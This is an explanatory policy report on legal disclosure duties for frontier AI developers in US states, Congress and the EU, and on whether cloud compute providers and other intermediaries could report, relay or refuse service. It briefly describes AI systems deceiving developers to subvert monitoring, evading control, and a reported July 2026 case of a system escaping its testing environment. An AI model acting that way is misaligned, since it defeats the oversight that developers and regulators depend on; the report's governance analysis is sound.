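# Disclosure duties for AI developers and the role of cloud and compute intermediaries

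## What is a disclosure duty, and what can an intermediary add?

A disclosure duty is a legal duty to give specified information to the public, a regulator or a business partner. Makers of packaged food owe one to shoppers, and companies that sell shares owe one to investors. Since 2024 the European Union, South Korea, California and a few other governments have placed such duties on the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Depending on where they operate, these developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risk, describe each new model, or report serious incidents to the authorities.

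Most of this information comes from the developer, who also does most of the checking. Heim, Fist and colleagues observed in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that governments often rely on AI companies' reports about themselves, and that these companies have growing incentives to obscure the results. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of national rules, found provisions on evaluating AI in seventeen jurisdictions. In eleven of them, most of those provisions leave testing to the party whose model or system is being tested. The survey also counted 144 public and private bodies with some role in governing AI, nine of them dedicated AI regulators.

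AI developers depend on companies that rent them computers, insure them, audit them and sell their securities. An intermediary duty is a legal requirement for such a company to report, pass on or demand information about the developer. Whether it would produce better information or cheaper compliance depends a good deal on what the company can see and what it loses by turning a customer away.

### Who receives the information, and what is in it

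Publication lets anyone compare a developer's promises with its conduct, but the developer will leave out trade secrets and anything that might help an attacker. A regulator can receive those details in confidence, but they are of little use unless its staff have the time and skill to read them. A business customer, usually a firm that builds a product on someone else's model, wants to know what the model does badly and which uses the developer forbids. European Union law entitles it to some of this information, and it can switch to another developer if the answers are poor.

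The disclosures differ in content as well as in recipient. A frontier AI framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. It describes the company's procedures, so it may stay much the same across several models. A developer publishes a transparency report with a new model, covering the model's uses, its limits and, for large developers, the assessment of its risks. An incident report describes a specific event. Each statute defines the critical safety incidents that a developer must report and sets a deadline. A confidential risk assessment goes only to officials and can cover models that the developer uses in-house and has never released.

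Anyone can check online whether a developer has published its framework, so an intermediary adds very little there. Outsiders find it much harder to learn whether the company follows the framework, whether a risk assessment left out an awkward test, or whether an incident went unreported. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) therefore set publication alongside third-party assessment, whistleblower protection, and a system for reporting harm after release. They reasoned that even a perfectly designed safety policy will not prevent every serious harm.

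### From the chip to the user

Frontier models need specialised chips, most famously Nvidia's. A compute provider buys these chips in large numbers, houses them in data centres with power and cooling, and rents them out. The developer uses thousands or tens of thousands at once to train a model, and then more to run it. A deployer builds the model into a product, such as a coding tool or a bank's help desk, where users type in requests.

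In practice, one company can fill more than one role in the chain. Google develops models and rents out computers, and some other developers run their own data centres. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) defines a compute provider as an entity that gives access to computing power and infrastructure, and suggests that the term might also have to cover capacity a technology company keeps for itself. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the scheme by building its own data centre. Intermediaries can also be bypassed after training, because some developers publish their model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run it without a large cloud company. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that oversight through intermediaries is necessary but insufficient.

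Insurers, auditors and securities underwriters are outside the chain and deal mostly with the developer. An insurer agrees to pay for some of a developer's or deployer's losses, so it has its own reason to ask about risk before it sets a price. An auditor examines a company's accounts, operations or compliance from outside, and *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) notes that certification often follows. An underwriter is a bank that brings a company's shares or bonds to market. To avoid liability for false statements under Section 11 of the US Securities Act, it must investigate what the company tells investors. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) discusses this task, known as due diligence.

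These firms also deal with the developer at different intervals. A compute provider meters the developer's usage by the hour. An insurer asks questions when a policy is up for renewal, and an underwriter may be involved once in several years, when the developer raises money from the public.

### Regulation with three parties

Political scientists have a general model for such arrangements. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal's *Theorizing regulatory intermediaries* (2017) puts an intermediary (I) at the centre of the usual picture of regulation, in which a regulator (R) makes rules for a target (T). The intermediary may supply expertise, help carry out the rules, monitor the target or build trust between the parties. Their companion essay, *Introducing regulatory intermediaries* (2017), gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which engages private auditors to monitor food imports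 alongside its own inspectors and empowers other private bodies to accredit those auditors. For AI, the target is the developer, and the intermediary could be any of the firms just described.

Intermediaries have goals of their own, however, so the volume's concluding essay, *Enriching the RIT framework*, treats the choice of intermediary as a problem. Intermediaries, like regulators, can fall under the influence of the regulated industry, which scholars call capture. Microsoft has a long partnership with OpenAI, as Amazon and Google have with Anthropic. A cloud company required to report on its largest customer would have an obvious motive not to do so.

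### Reporting, relaying and refusing

Suppose that a developer rents 20,000 chips from a cloud company for five months. A law could involve the cloud company in three ways.

- Under a duty to report, the cloud company tells the regulator what it has itself observed: the customer's name, the dates, the number of chips.
- Under a duty to relay, the developer hands its framework or risk assessment to the cloud company, which passes the document on without vouching for it.
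- Under a duty to refuse, the cloud company may not supply the chips until the developer has made the disclosure that the law requires.

Reporting yields evidence that does not depend on the developer's word, but this evidence shows who the customer is and how much computing power it uses, not whether its AI is safe. Heim and colleagues thought that providers could also learn to distinguish training from other work. They did not think a provider could currently confirm that a customer had run a particular safety evaluation without direct access to its code and data.

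An intermediary that simply relays a developer's safety information also passes on any errors in it. *AI Governance through Markets* cites a catalogue of 43 questionable research practices that misrepresent what AI systems can do but fall short of outright misconduct, and an intermediary would relay the results of all of them. It might also keep a dated copy of what it relays, which would make it harder for the developer to change its account later.

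A cloud company can strengthen a disclosure duty by refusing to supply compute to developers that don't comply. A fine arrives long after the breach, but a developer without chips cannot train at all. The cloud company must then either judge whether a disclosure is good enough or check only that a document exists. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo describes how American regulators already make firms in other industries write inspection rights into their contracts and pressure or punish business partners who break the rules. He thinks this could help regulators who are short of resources, but that poor design could create unaccountable private power.

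Heim and colleagues proposed a broader set of roles for compute providers: securing AI systems against theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules by restricting access. They distinguished record keeping from reporting. A provider can store usage data and hand it over only when an authority with legal power asks for it, which is a much lighter obligation than a standing duty to inform. Their precedents included airlines, which keep passenger records, verify identities and deny boarding in specified cases, and banks, which do roughly the same with accounts and payments. They were writing in the context of US Executive Order 14110 on AI, which the government has since rescinded.

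### When a gatekeeper duty works

The classic analysis of refusal comes from Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, who studied the liability of private parties able to disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from the wrongdoer. On that definition a cloud company with a duty to refuse is a gatekeeper. One that reports and goes on serving the customer is closer to what Kraakman called a whistleblower. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out Kraakman's four conditions for imposing a gatekeeper duty:

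1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer cannot deter it.
2. Private incentives to act as a gatekeeper are missing or inadequate.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whatever alternatives the market offers.
4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent third parties, such as the honest customers who have to put up with the checks.

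Frontier developers do not fit the condition on penalties neatly. Direct enforcement tends to fail when wrongdoers are hard to find or too poor to pay, while the largest AI companies are few, famous and rich. If one of them fails to publish a framework, the state can fine it. But a penalty does little to deter concealment when nobody notices the breach. A cloud company can easily check that a framework is online, but it has no easy way to find out whether the contents are true. So compute providers are least likely to catch the breaches that most need a gatekeeper. An auditor with access to the developer's staff and files might do better.

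Far fewer companies can host frontier training than can provide a bank account, so it is harder for a developer to shop around for a lax provider. But a developer can build its own data centre or rent compute abroad, and Heim and colleagues thought their scheme depended on many countries adopting it. An insurer that pays for accidents already has some reason to investigate, whereas a compute provider earns more when its customers train more.

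Gatekeepers in finance have a mixed record. Tuch lists well-known flaws: they may care more about escaping liability than about preventing wrongdoing, they depend on fees from the clients they monitor, and when several work on one transaction, they leave gaps between them. He examines a remedy that Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels based on the rules against money laundering. Gatekeepers would have to report any suspicion to a regulator, and in return would gain immunity from later legal action as long as they kept acting in good faith.

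It is hard to decide how far the immunity should go. If courts read it narrowly, an underwriter that reports a suspicion still has to complete its due diligence, and its report may count as proof that it had seen warning signs, which could increase its liability. A broad reading would let the underwriter file a report and stop looking. Tuch supported the proposal anyway, with an extension to encourage gatekeepers on the same deal to share information. A legislature that gave cloud companies both a duty to report and a duty to refuse would have to settle the same question.

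### Compute thresholds

A disclosure law also has to define which developers it covers. Many laws do this partly with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a duty applies. This computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. California's law sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and the European Union's sets it at 10^25.

These numbers mean little until one turns them into time and money. Take Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, and assume that it sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second over a long training run. Then:

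10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69 million chip-hours

At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to roughly $140 million. The developer with 20,000 chips for five months (about 72 million chip-hours) would just cross the threshold if it used them all to train one model. For 10^25 FLOP, the required chip-hours and the cost are a tenth as large.

| Threshold | H100 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | At $3 | At $4.50 | Time on 20,000 chips |
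|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | $14 million | $21 million | $31 million | about 2 weeks |
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | $140 million | $210 million | $310 million | nearly 5 months |

The $2 assumption is now low. Silicon Data figures reported by the Russian technology site iXBT in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) put H100 rent just under $2 in January 2026 and close to $3 by August. The cloud company Nebius announced that its on-demand price would rise from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*, though anyone renting 20,000 chips would presumably negotiate a lower price. The sustained speed is also an assumption, and halving it would double the hours and the cost. None of these sums includes salaries, data or failed experiments.

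A threshold is based on the scale of training, which is at best a rough guide to danger. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that thresholds are often imperfect but necessary. They mentioned the number of users as another possible measure, and advised lawmakers to provide for changing both the metric and the threshold value. Among the jurisdictions in the *Mapping* survey, only the European Union and South Korea tie a duty to a property of the model, and their thresholds differ.

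Such a threshold is convenient for compute providers because they bill in chip-hours and can estimate from their own accounts which customers might be getting close. These estimates can be too low or too high. A developer that splits its training between two providers may appear to be under the threshold in each provider's accounts, and a customer that runs a popular finished model may use as many chip-hours as one that trains a new model. Most customers are far below the threshold. A start-up that spends $1 million on H100s at $2 an hour gets 500,000 chip-hours, or about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a fourteenth of the lower threshold. That much compute would not by itself trigger a disclosure duty, though the start-up's cloud provider might still have to verify its identity.

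## What must frontier developers disclose in the United States?

Almost all American disclosure law for frontier developers is state law. California passed the first statute in 2025, New York and Illinois followed with similar ones, and a bill in Congress would replace the disclosure duties in all three. All four measures start from the same compute threshold.

### Whom California's law covers

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The statute, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, so a developer that stops just short of the threshold can cross it later by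 improving the same model. The law apparently does not cover a company that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model, because the definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use.

A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates, meaning companies under common control, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up owned by a technology giant therefore counts as large immediately, but a minority investor's revenue is included only if its stake gives it control. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million and required independent audits from 2030. Legislators raised the threshold and dropped the audit requirement in response to opposition, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They also wrote in the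 act's findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

The duties revolve around catastrophic risk, which has a narrow definition. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of three ways:

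- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. Biased decisions, fraud that people commit with a model's help, and harm that builds up over thousands of small incidents all fall outside the definition, however large the total.

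### What every frontier developer owes

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the developer's web address, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. Developers that already publish a system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a new model, can include these items there.

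None of these seven items requires the developer to explain how dangerous the model is, and a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue could comply with a page of text.

Incident reports are more demanding. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The form asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Members of the public can file reports too. Four kinds of event qualify:

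1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

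The requirement of death or injury excludes many incidents. If thieves copied the weights of the most capable model in California, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first item until somebody was hurt. In a statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana described a July 2026 incident in which an advanced AI system "broke out of its own developer's testing environment" and reached systems it was never supposed to touch. If an escape like this hurts nobody and does no damage on a catastrophic scale, California requires a report only under the fourth item. The developer alone then judges whether its model deceived it and how much the deception raised the risk of a catastrophe, even though it has an obvious interest in the answer.

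The act also prohibits any frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

### What only large developers owe

A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, among them the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, its mitigations, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, its response to incidents, and the risks from its internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

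A developer violates California law if it fails to follow its own framework, but the state doesn't set the thresholds or approve the mitigations in it. This gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer general language, because a promise to consider outside testing is much easier to keep than a promise to commission it for every model.

A large developer's transparency report must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps the developer took under its framework. Smaller developers do not have to report this information.

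Transparency reports do not cover models that only the developer's own staff use, because the duty to report applies when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These confidential summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. They may be the only safety information that anyone in government receives about a powerful unreleased model.

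### Whistleblowers, secrecy and penalties

SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Frontier developers may not stop them from reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the company's retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

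Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update an employee who makes a report every month on the investigation, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. These protections may do more than companies' formal reports to expose incidents that a company would rather hide, because a covered employee can know what happened inside a model test, while a cloud provider or an insurer usually cannot. But an engineer whose job has nothing to do with safety has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

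Much of what developers disclose never reaches the public. They may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. They must keep the unredacted information for five years but need not send it to the state. Incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will produce an anonymous, aggregate report on incidents each year. Because there are so few frontier developers, the office will find it hard to say much about any one incident without revealing which developer was involved.

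The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a developer that has just passed the revenue threshold, each penalty is at most 0.2% of its annual revenue. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so the act sets no fine for a smaller one that breaks the law by concealing a critical safety incident.

SB 53 places no duties on compute providers. Each year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, and it must consider whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered. Compute providers' billing records could be useful for that verification.

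### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally rather different from California's law, but amendments have brought it close. Illinois then built on both with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois act closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) suggests that the three laws were intentionally coordinated.

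| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Scope | Models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds | Same thresholds |
| Content | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports, internal-use summaries | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports, registration | As in California, plus a disclosure statement and yearly audits |
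| Recipient | Public; Office of Emergency Services | Public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Public; emergency management agency; attorney general |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

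The laws differ most in how quickly developers must report incidents. From January 2027, a developer subject to all three laws will probably find it easiest to meet the 72-hour deadline everywhere, at least where an incident meets all three definitions. California would then get its reports 12 days sooner than its own law requires. But three days after an escape or a theft, the developer may not know what happened, and its first report may contain little information.

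In Illinois, the developer sends its incident report to the attorney general and to a state agency, the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The agency also receives regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). That page describes the act as applying to large developers. According to the more precise summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), large developers must write the framework, but frontier developers in general must report incidents.

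According to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the Illinois duties that begin on 1 January 2027 include the disclosure statement and incident reporting, and the audits begin a year later. In *Illinois takes aim at frontier AI* (2026), written before the governor signed the act, MS Law Group expected most operational requirements to apply by 2028. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so people who are harmed cannot sue under it.

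Other states have done less. Connecticut has a narrower law, and Utah's HB 286 failed. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that Virginia has told officials to study a system of independent verification without requiring anything of developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as further signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks.

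### The missing federal duty

No federal statute imposes a general duty on developers to tell the public or an agency about dangerous model behaviour, such as deceiving testers or breaking into another company's computers. Other federal laws may apply to some of the consequences. Listed companies must disclose certain material facts to investors, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive consumers. A privately held developer that says nothing may breach neither rule.

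In 2023, Executive Order 14110 directed developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report their training activities and safety test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and has since relied on voluntary arrangements, under which a company that left out an unfavorable finding would break its commitment but not the law. Shortly before June 2026, he signed an order for voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with him. It left room for future regulation but consisted largely of voluntary measures, such as internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*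 (2026).

The states partly fill this gap even for people who live elsewhere, since anyone can read a framework published online. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Reason that any comprehensive AI regulation in California would probably become the national standard in practice, because so many AI companies are based there and the market is so large. But developers' confidential reports go to state agencies. California's agency may share incident reports with the federal government, but the law does not require it to.

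### The FRONTIER Act

A bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would create a federal disclosure duty. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House received it on 23 July 2026 and referred it to two committees the same day. Its main sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates Obernolte's bill to June, perhaps because he and Trahan published a much broader draft that month, the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Trahan proposed a revised FRONTIER Act in November.

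As its sponsors introduced it, the bill borrows much of California's vocabulary. Every frontier developer would publish transparency reports and report incidents, and large ones would also publish a framework and send in quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. The reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. In the text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), though, several changes would give the government more information than California gets:

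- **Incidents.** Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and loss of control of a model would count as critical safety incidents even if nobody is hurt. The developer would have 72 hours from the time it had enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.
- **Redactions.** A developer that blacked out part of a public document would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy.
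- **Frameworks.** The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements, so a developer could no longer protect itself by promising very little.
- **Schedule.** A large developer that wanted to report on internal use less often than every three months would need the Under Secretary's agreement.

The July escape would be much easier to classify under this definition than under California's. The developer would only have to determine whether it had lost control of the model, not whether anyone had been injured or deceived.

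Penalties would also rise. The maximum is again $1 million per violation, but each day of a continuing violation would count separately, so a framework 30 days late could lead to $30 million in penalties. The clause covers every frontier developer. The bill is more lenient on false statements. It bans them only in transparency reports, and only if the developer knows they are inaccurate or misleading, whereas California's ban does not require such knowledge.

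Large developers would have to register every year and pay a fee. The registration statement would list the company's names, offices, contacts and main owners. For a privately held company, this means everyone with a stake of 5% or more, now or in the previous five years. These details identify the developer, much like those a bank collects from a customer, but don't cover the safety of its models. Large developers would also need a yearly audit, and the very largest would need continuing outside assessment.

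One power in the bill could apply to compute providers. If a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could order the developer to suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates, and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with the developer in the suspended activity. A cloud company that kept supplying chips for the training run after learning of the order might well fit that description, and the penalty would be up to $10 million a day. This duty to refuse service would begin with an official order, so the cloud company would not have to judge the developer's safety documents itself.

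### Anthropic's draft, and who counts as large

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has shared a draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. The bill would require the developers it covers to protect whistleblowers, publish safety plans, test their models for serious risks, report publicly on each new model, and notify the Department of Commerce of major safety incidents. Outside evaluators would review the developers regularly. The department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to block a model, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary could issue the order himself.

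The two proposals resemble each other and the state laws on disclosure, but differ more on whom to regulate. The draft builds on a framework that Anthropic published in June 2026, which covers developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer must have had both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. California's test uses only revenue, from any source.

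These tests can produce opposite results. Suppose three companies have each trained a model large enough to meet every threshold, and each has had steady finances for three years.

| Company | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI spending | Large in California? | Large under the FRONTIER Act? | Within Anthropic's framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research lab with no product | None | $2 billion | No | No | Yes |
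| Growing start-up | $100 million, all from AI | $500 million | No | Yes | No |
| Retailer with an AI division | $50 billion, almost none from AI | $200 million | Yes | No | No |

The research lab is the most worrying case. It might use a very capable model only internally, and neither California nor the FRONTIER Act would require it to publish a framework or report on internal use. A revenue test spares young companies, but it measures sales rather than what their models can do. Spending on computing power is a somewhat better measure of the risk, and compute providers could help verify it. The largest developers meet all three tests. Anthropic's rules would bind Anthropic and its main rivals, which already publish much of this material, so the added cost might be modest.

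Neither proposal is close to becoming law. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a frontier safety statute. If both chambers don't approve the FRONTIER Act before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The next Congress may be more receptive, since Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and Crowell & Moring reports that members of both parties support compulsory frameworks for frontier developers. But the president can still veto a bill, and AP notes that he has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry. Lau, Frame and colleagues think the states may act faster than Congress (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

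### A floor or a ceiling

When Congress acts, it will have to decide what happens to the state laws. A federal floor sets a minimum that every developer must meet, and any state may require more. A federal ceiling stops states from requiring more, and can stop them from enforcing any rules of their own on the subject. Lawyers call it preemption when federal law displaces state law.

If federal law gave developers 72 hours to report the theft of a model's weights and Illinois wanted to require a report within 24, the outcome would depend on whether the federal rule was a floor or a ceiling. A floor would let Illinois pass its stricter rule, and developers there would have to meet both. A ceiling would block the Illinois rule, even if the federal agency had no staff to read the reports.

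The June draft would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The override would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project objected, in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The FRONTIER Act's override is narrower but has no end date. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. States could still pass laws to protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, set rules for their own purchases, and apply general laws that do not single out AI developers.

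The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers existing statutes. A developer would argue that California can no longer enforce SB 53, and California might reply that SB 53's obligations predate the federal ones. The sponsors' aim is fairly clear, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind the clause is meant to cover. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive, because the clause concerns disclosure by developers, not by their employees.

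Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argues that a uniform national standard would prevent a patchwork of state regulations. This argument is stronger as a prediction than as a description of the current three laws, which share their thresholds and most of their vocabulary. A developer can deal with their different deadlines by keeping to the shortest. If ten more states pass laws with ten definitions of a critical safety incident, a developer might have to decide within three days which definitions an event meets, and small differences between them would become expensive.

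A ceiling also makes the public depend on one government's willingness to enforce the law. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this risk by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports and sue for penalties, though they could not sue over a violation that the federal attorney general was already pursuing. But the Act could also leave a gap in enforcement. Large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish a federal framework, while the preemption clause has no such delay. If courts read the clause to cover existing laws, California might lose the power to enforce its framework duty months before the federal duty began.

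The clause may leave states more room to impose duties on intermediaries. It covers obligations on AI developers, meaning companies that build, train or own a model, which excludes a cloud company that only rents out chips. A state could probably still require that company to report how much computing power a customer had used. A rule forbidding it to serve any developer without a published risk assessment would be easier to challenge, because the developer could argue that the state was indirectly imposing a disclosure duty. Google would be harder to classify because it is both a developer and a compute provider.

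## What must they disclose in the European Union, South Korea and China?

The European Union's AI Act covers many more developers than the American state laws. Any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must provide some information about it, wherever the company is based and whatever its revenue. South Korea's safety duties start at the same compute threshold as California's. China sets no compute threshold, but a developer must file with the internet regulator before offering a chatbot to the public.

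### Which models the AI Act covers

The Act calls a model's developer its "provider", a term unrelated to renting out computers. The developer of any general-purpose model must supply documents and publish a summary of the model's training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also assess and reduce the model's dangers and report serious incidents.

As a rule of thumb, the European Commission, the EU's executive, treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. A start-up that spends $1 million on H100s at $2 an hour gets about seven times that much compute. If it used all that compute to train one language model and sold access in Europe, it would have to provide the documents and the summary, but not an assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a developer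 itself only if the changes take more than a third of the original training compute, so ordinary fine-tuning does not count.

The compute threshold for systemic risk is much higher. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and can change the threshold as hardware and algorithms improve.

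According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the threshold, or after it learns that the model will. It may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but if the Commission is not persuaded, the full duties apply. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk, leaving out trade secrets.

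A developer that books 20,000 H100s to train one model for five months knows in advance that the model will cross the threshold, so it may have to notify the Commission before training begins. The compute provider also knows about the booking, but neither article requires the provider to tell anyone. If the developer doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission has to find out about the model some other way before it can designate it.

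### Documents for officials and the public

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep up-to-date technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the developer hands this over only at the request of a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The documentation includes the amount of compute used in training, and the Commission can set rules for measuring it so that the figures can be compared and verified.

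Developers must publish a summary of the content used for training. The European Commission's template asks for the main sources, including the largest websites the developer scraped, though small firms may name fewer. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives developers until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025. They may leave gaps where the information is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve, as long as they state and justify the gaps. The summary is mainly useful to authors and publishers who want to know whether a developer used their work, and it does not show whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

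The exemption for open-source models covers only some of these duties. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage. The developer then does not have to document the model for officials or for firms that build on it, but must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so an open model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would normally qualify, but one trained with 2 × 10^25 would not. Exempting the smaller model makes some sense because firms that build on it can examine the weights themselves, though they cannot learn from the weights what the developer found in its tests.

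### Information already moves along the supply chain

Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, a developer must give companies that build on its model, such as a maker of recruitment software, enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own duties under the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XII* page reproduces the minimum that the developer must provide, starting with a general description of the model. The developer may still protect its trade secrets. If it withholds required information, the software company can complain to the Commission, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that a well-supported complaint can give the AI Office grounds to open an inquiry.

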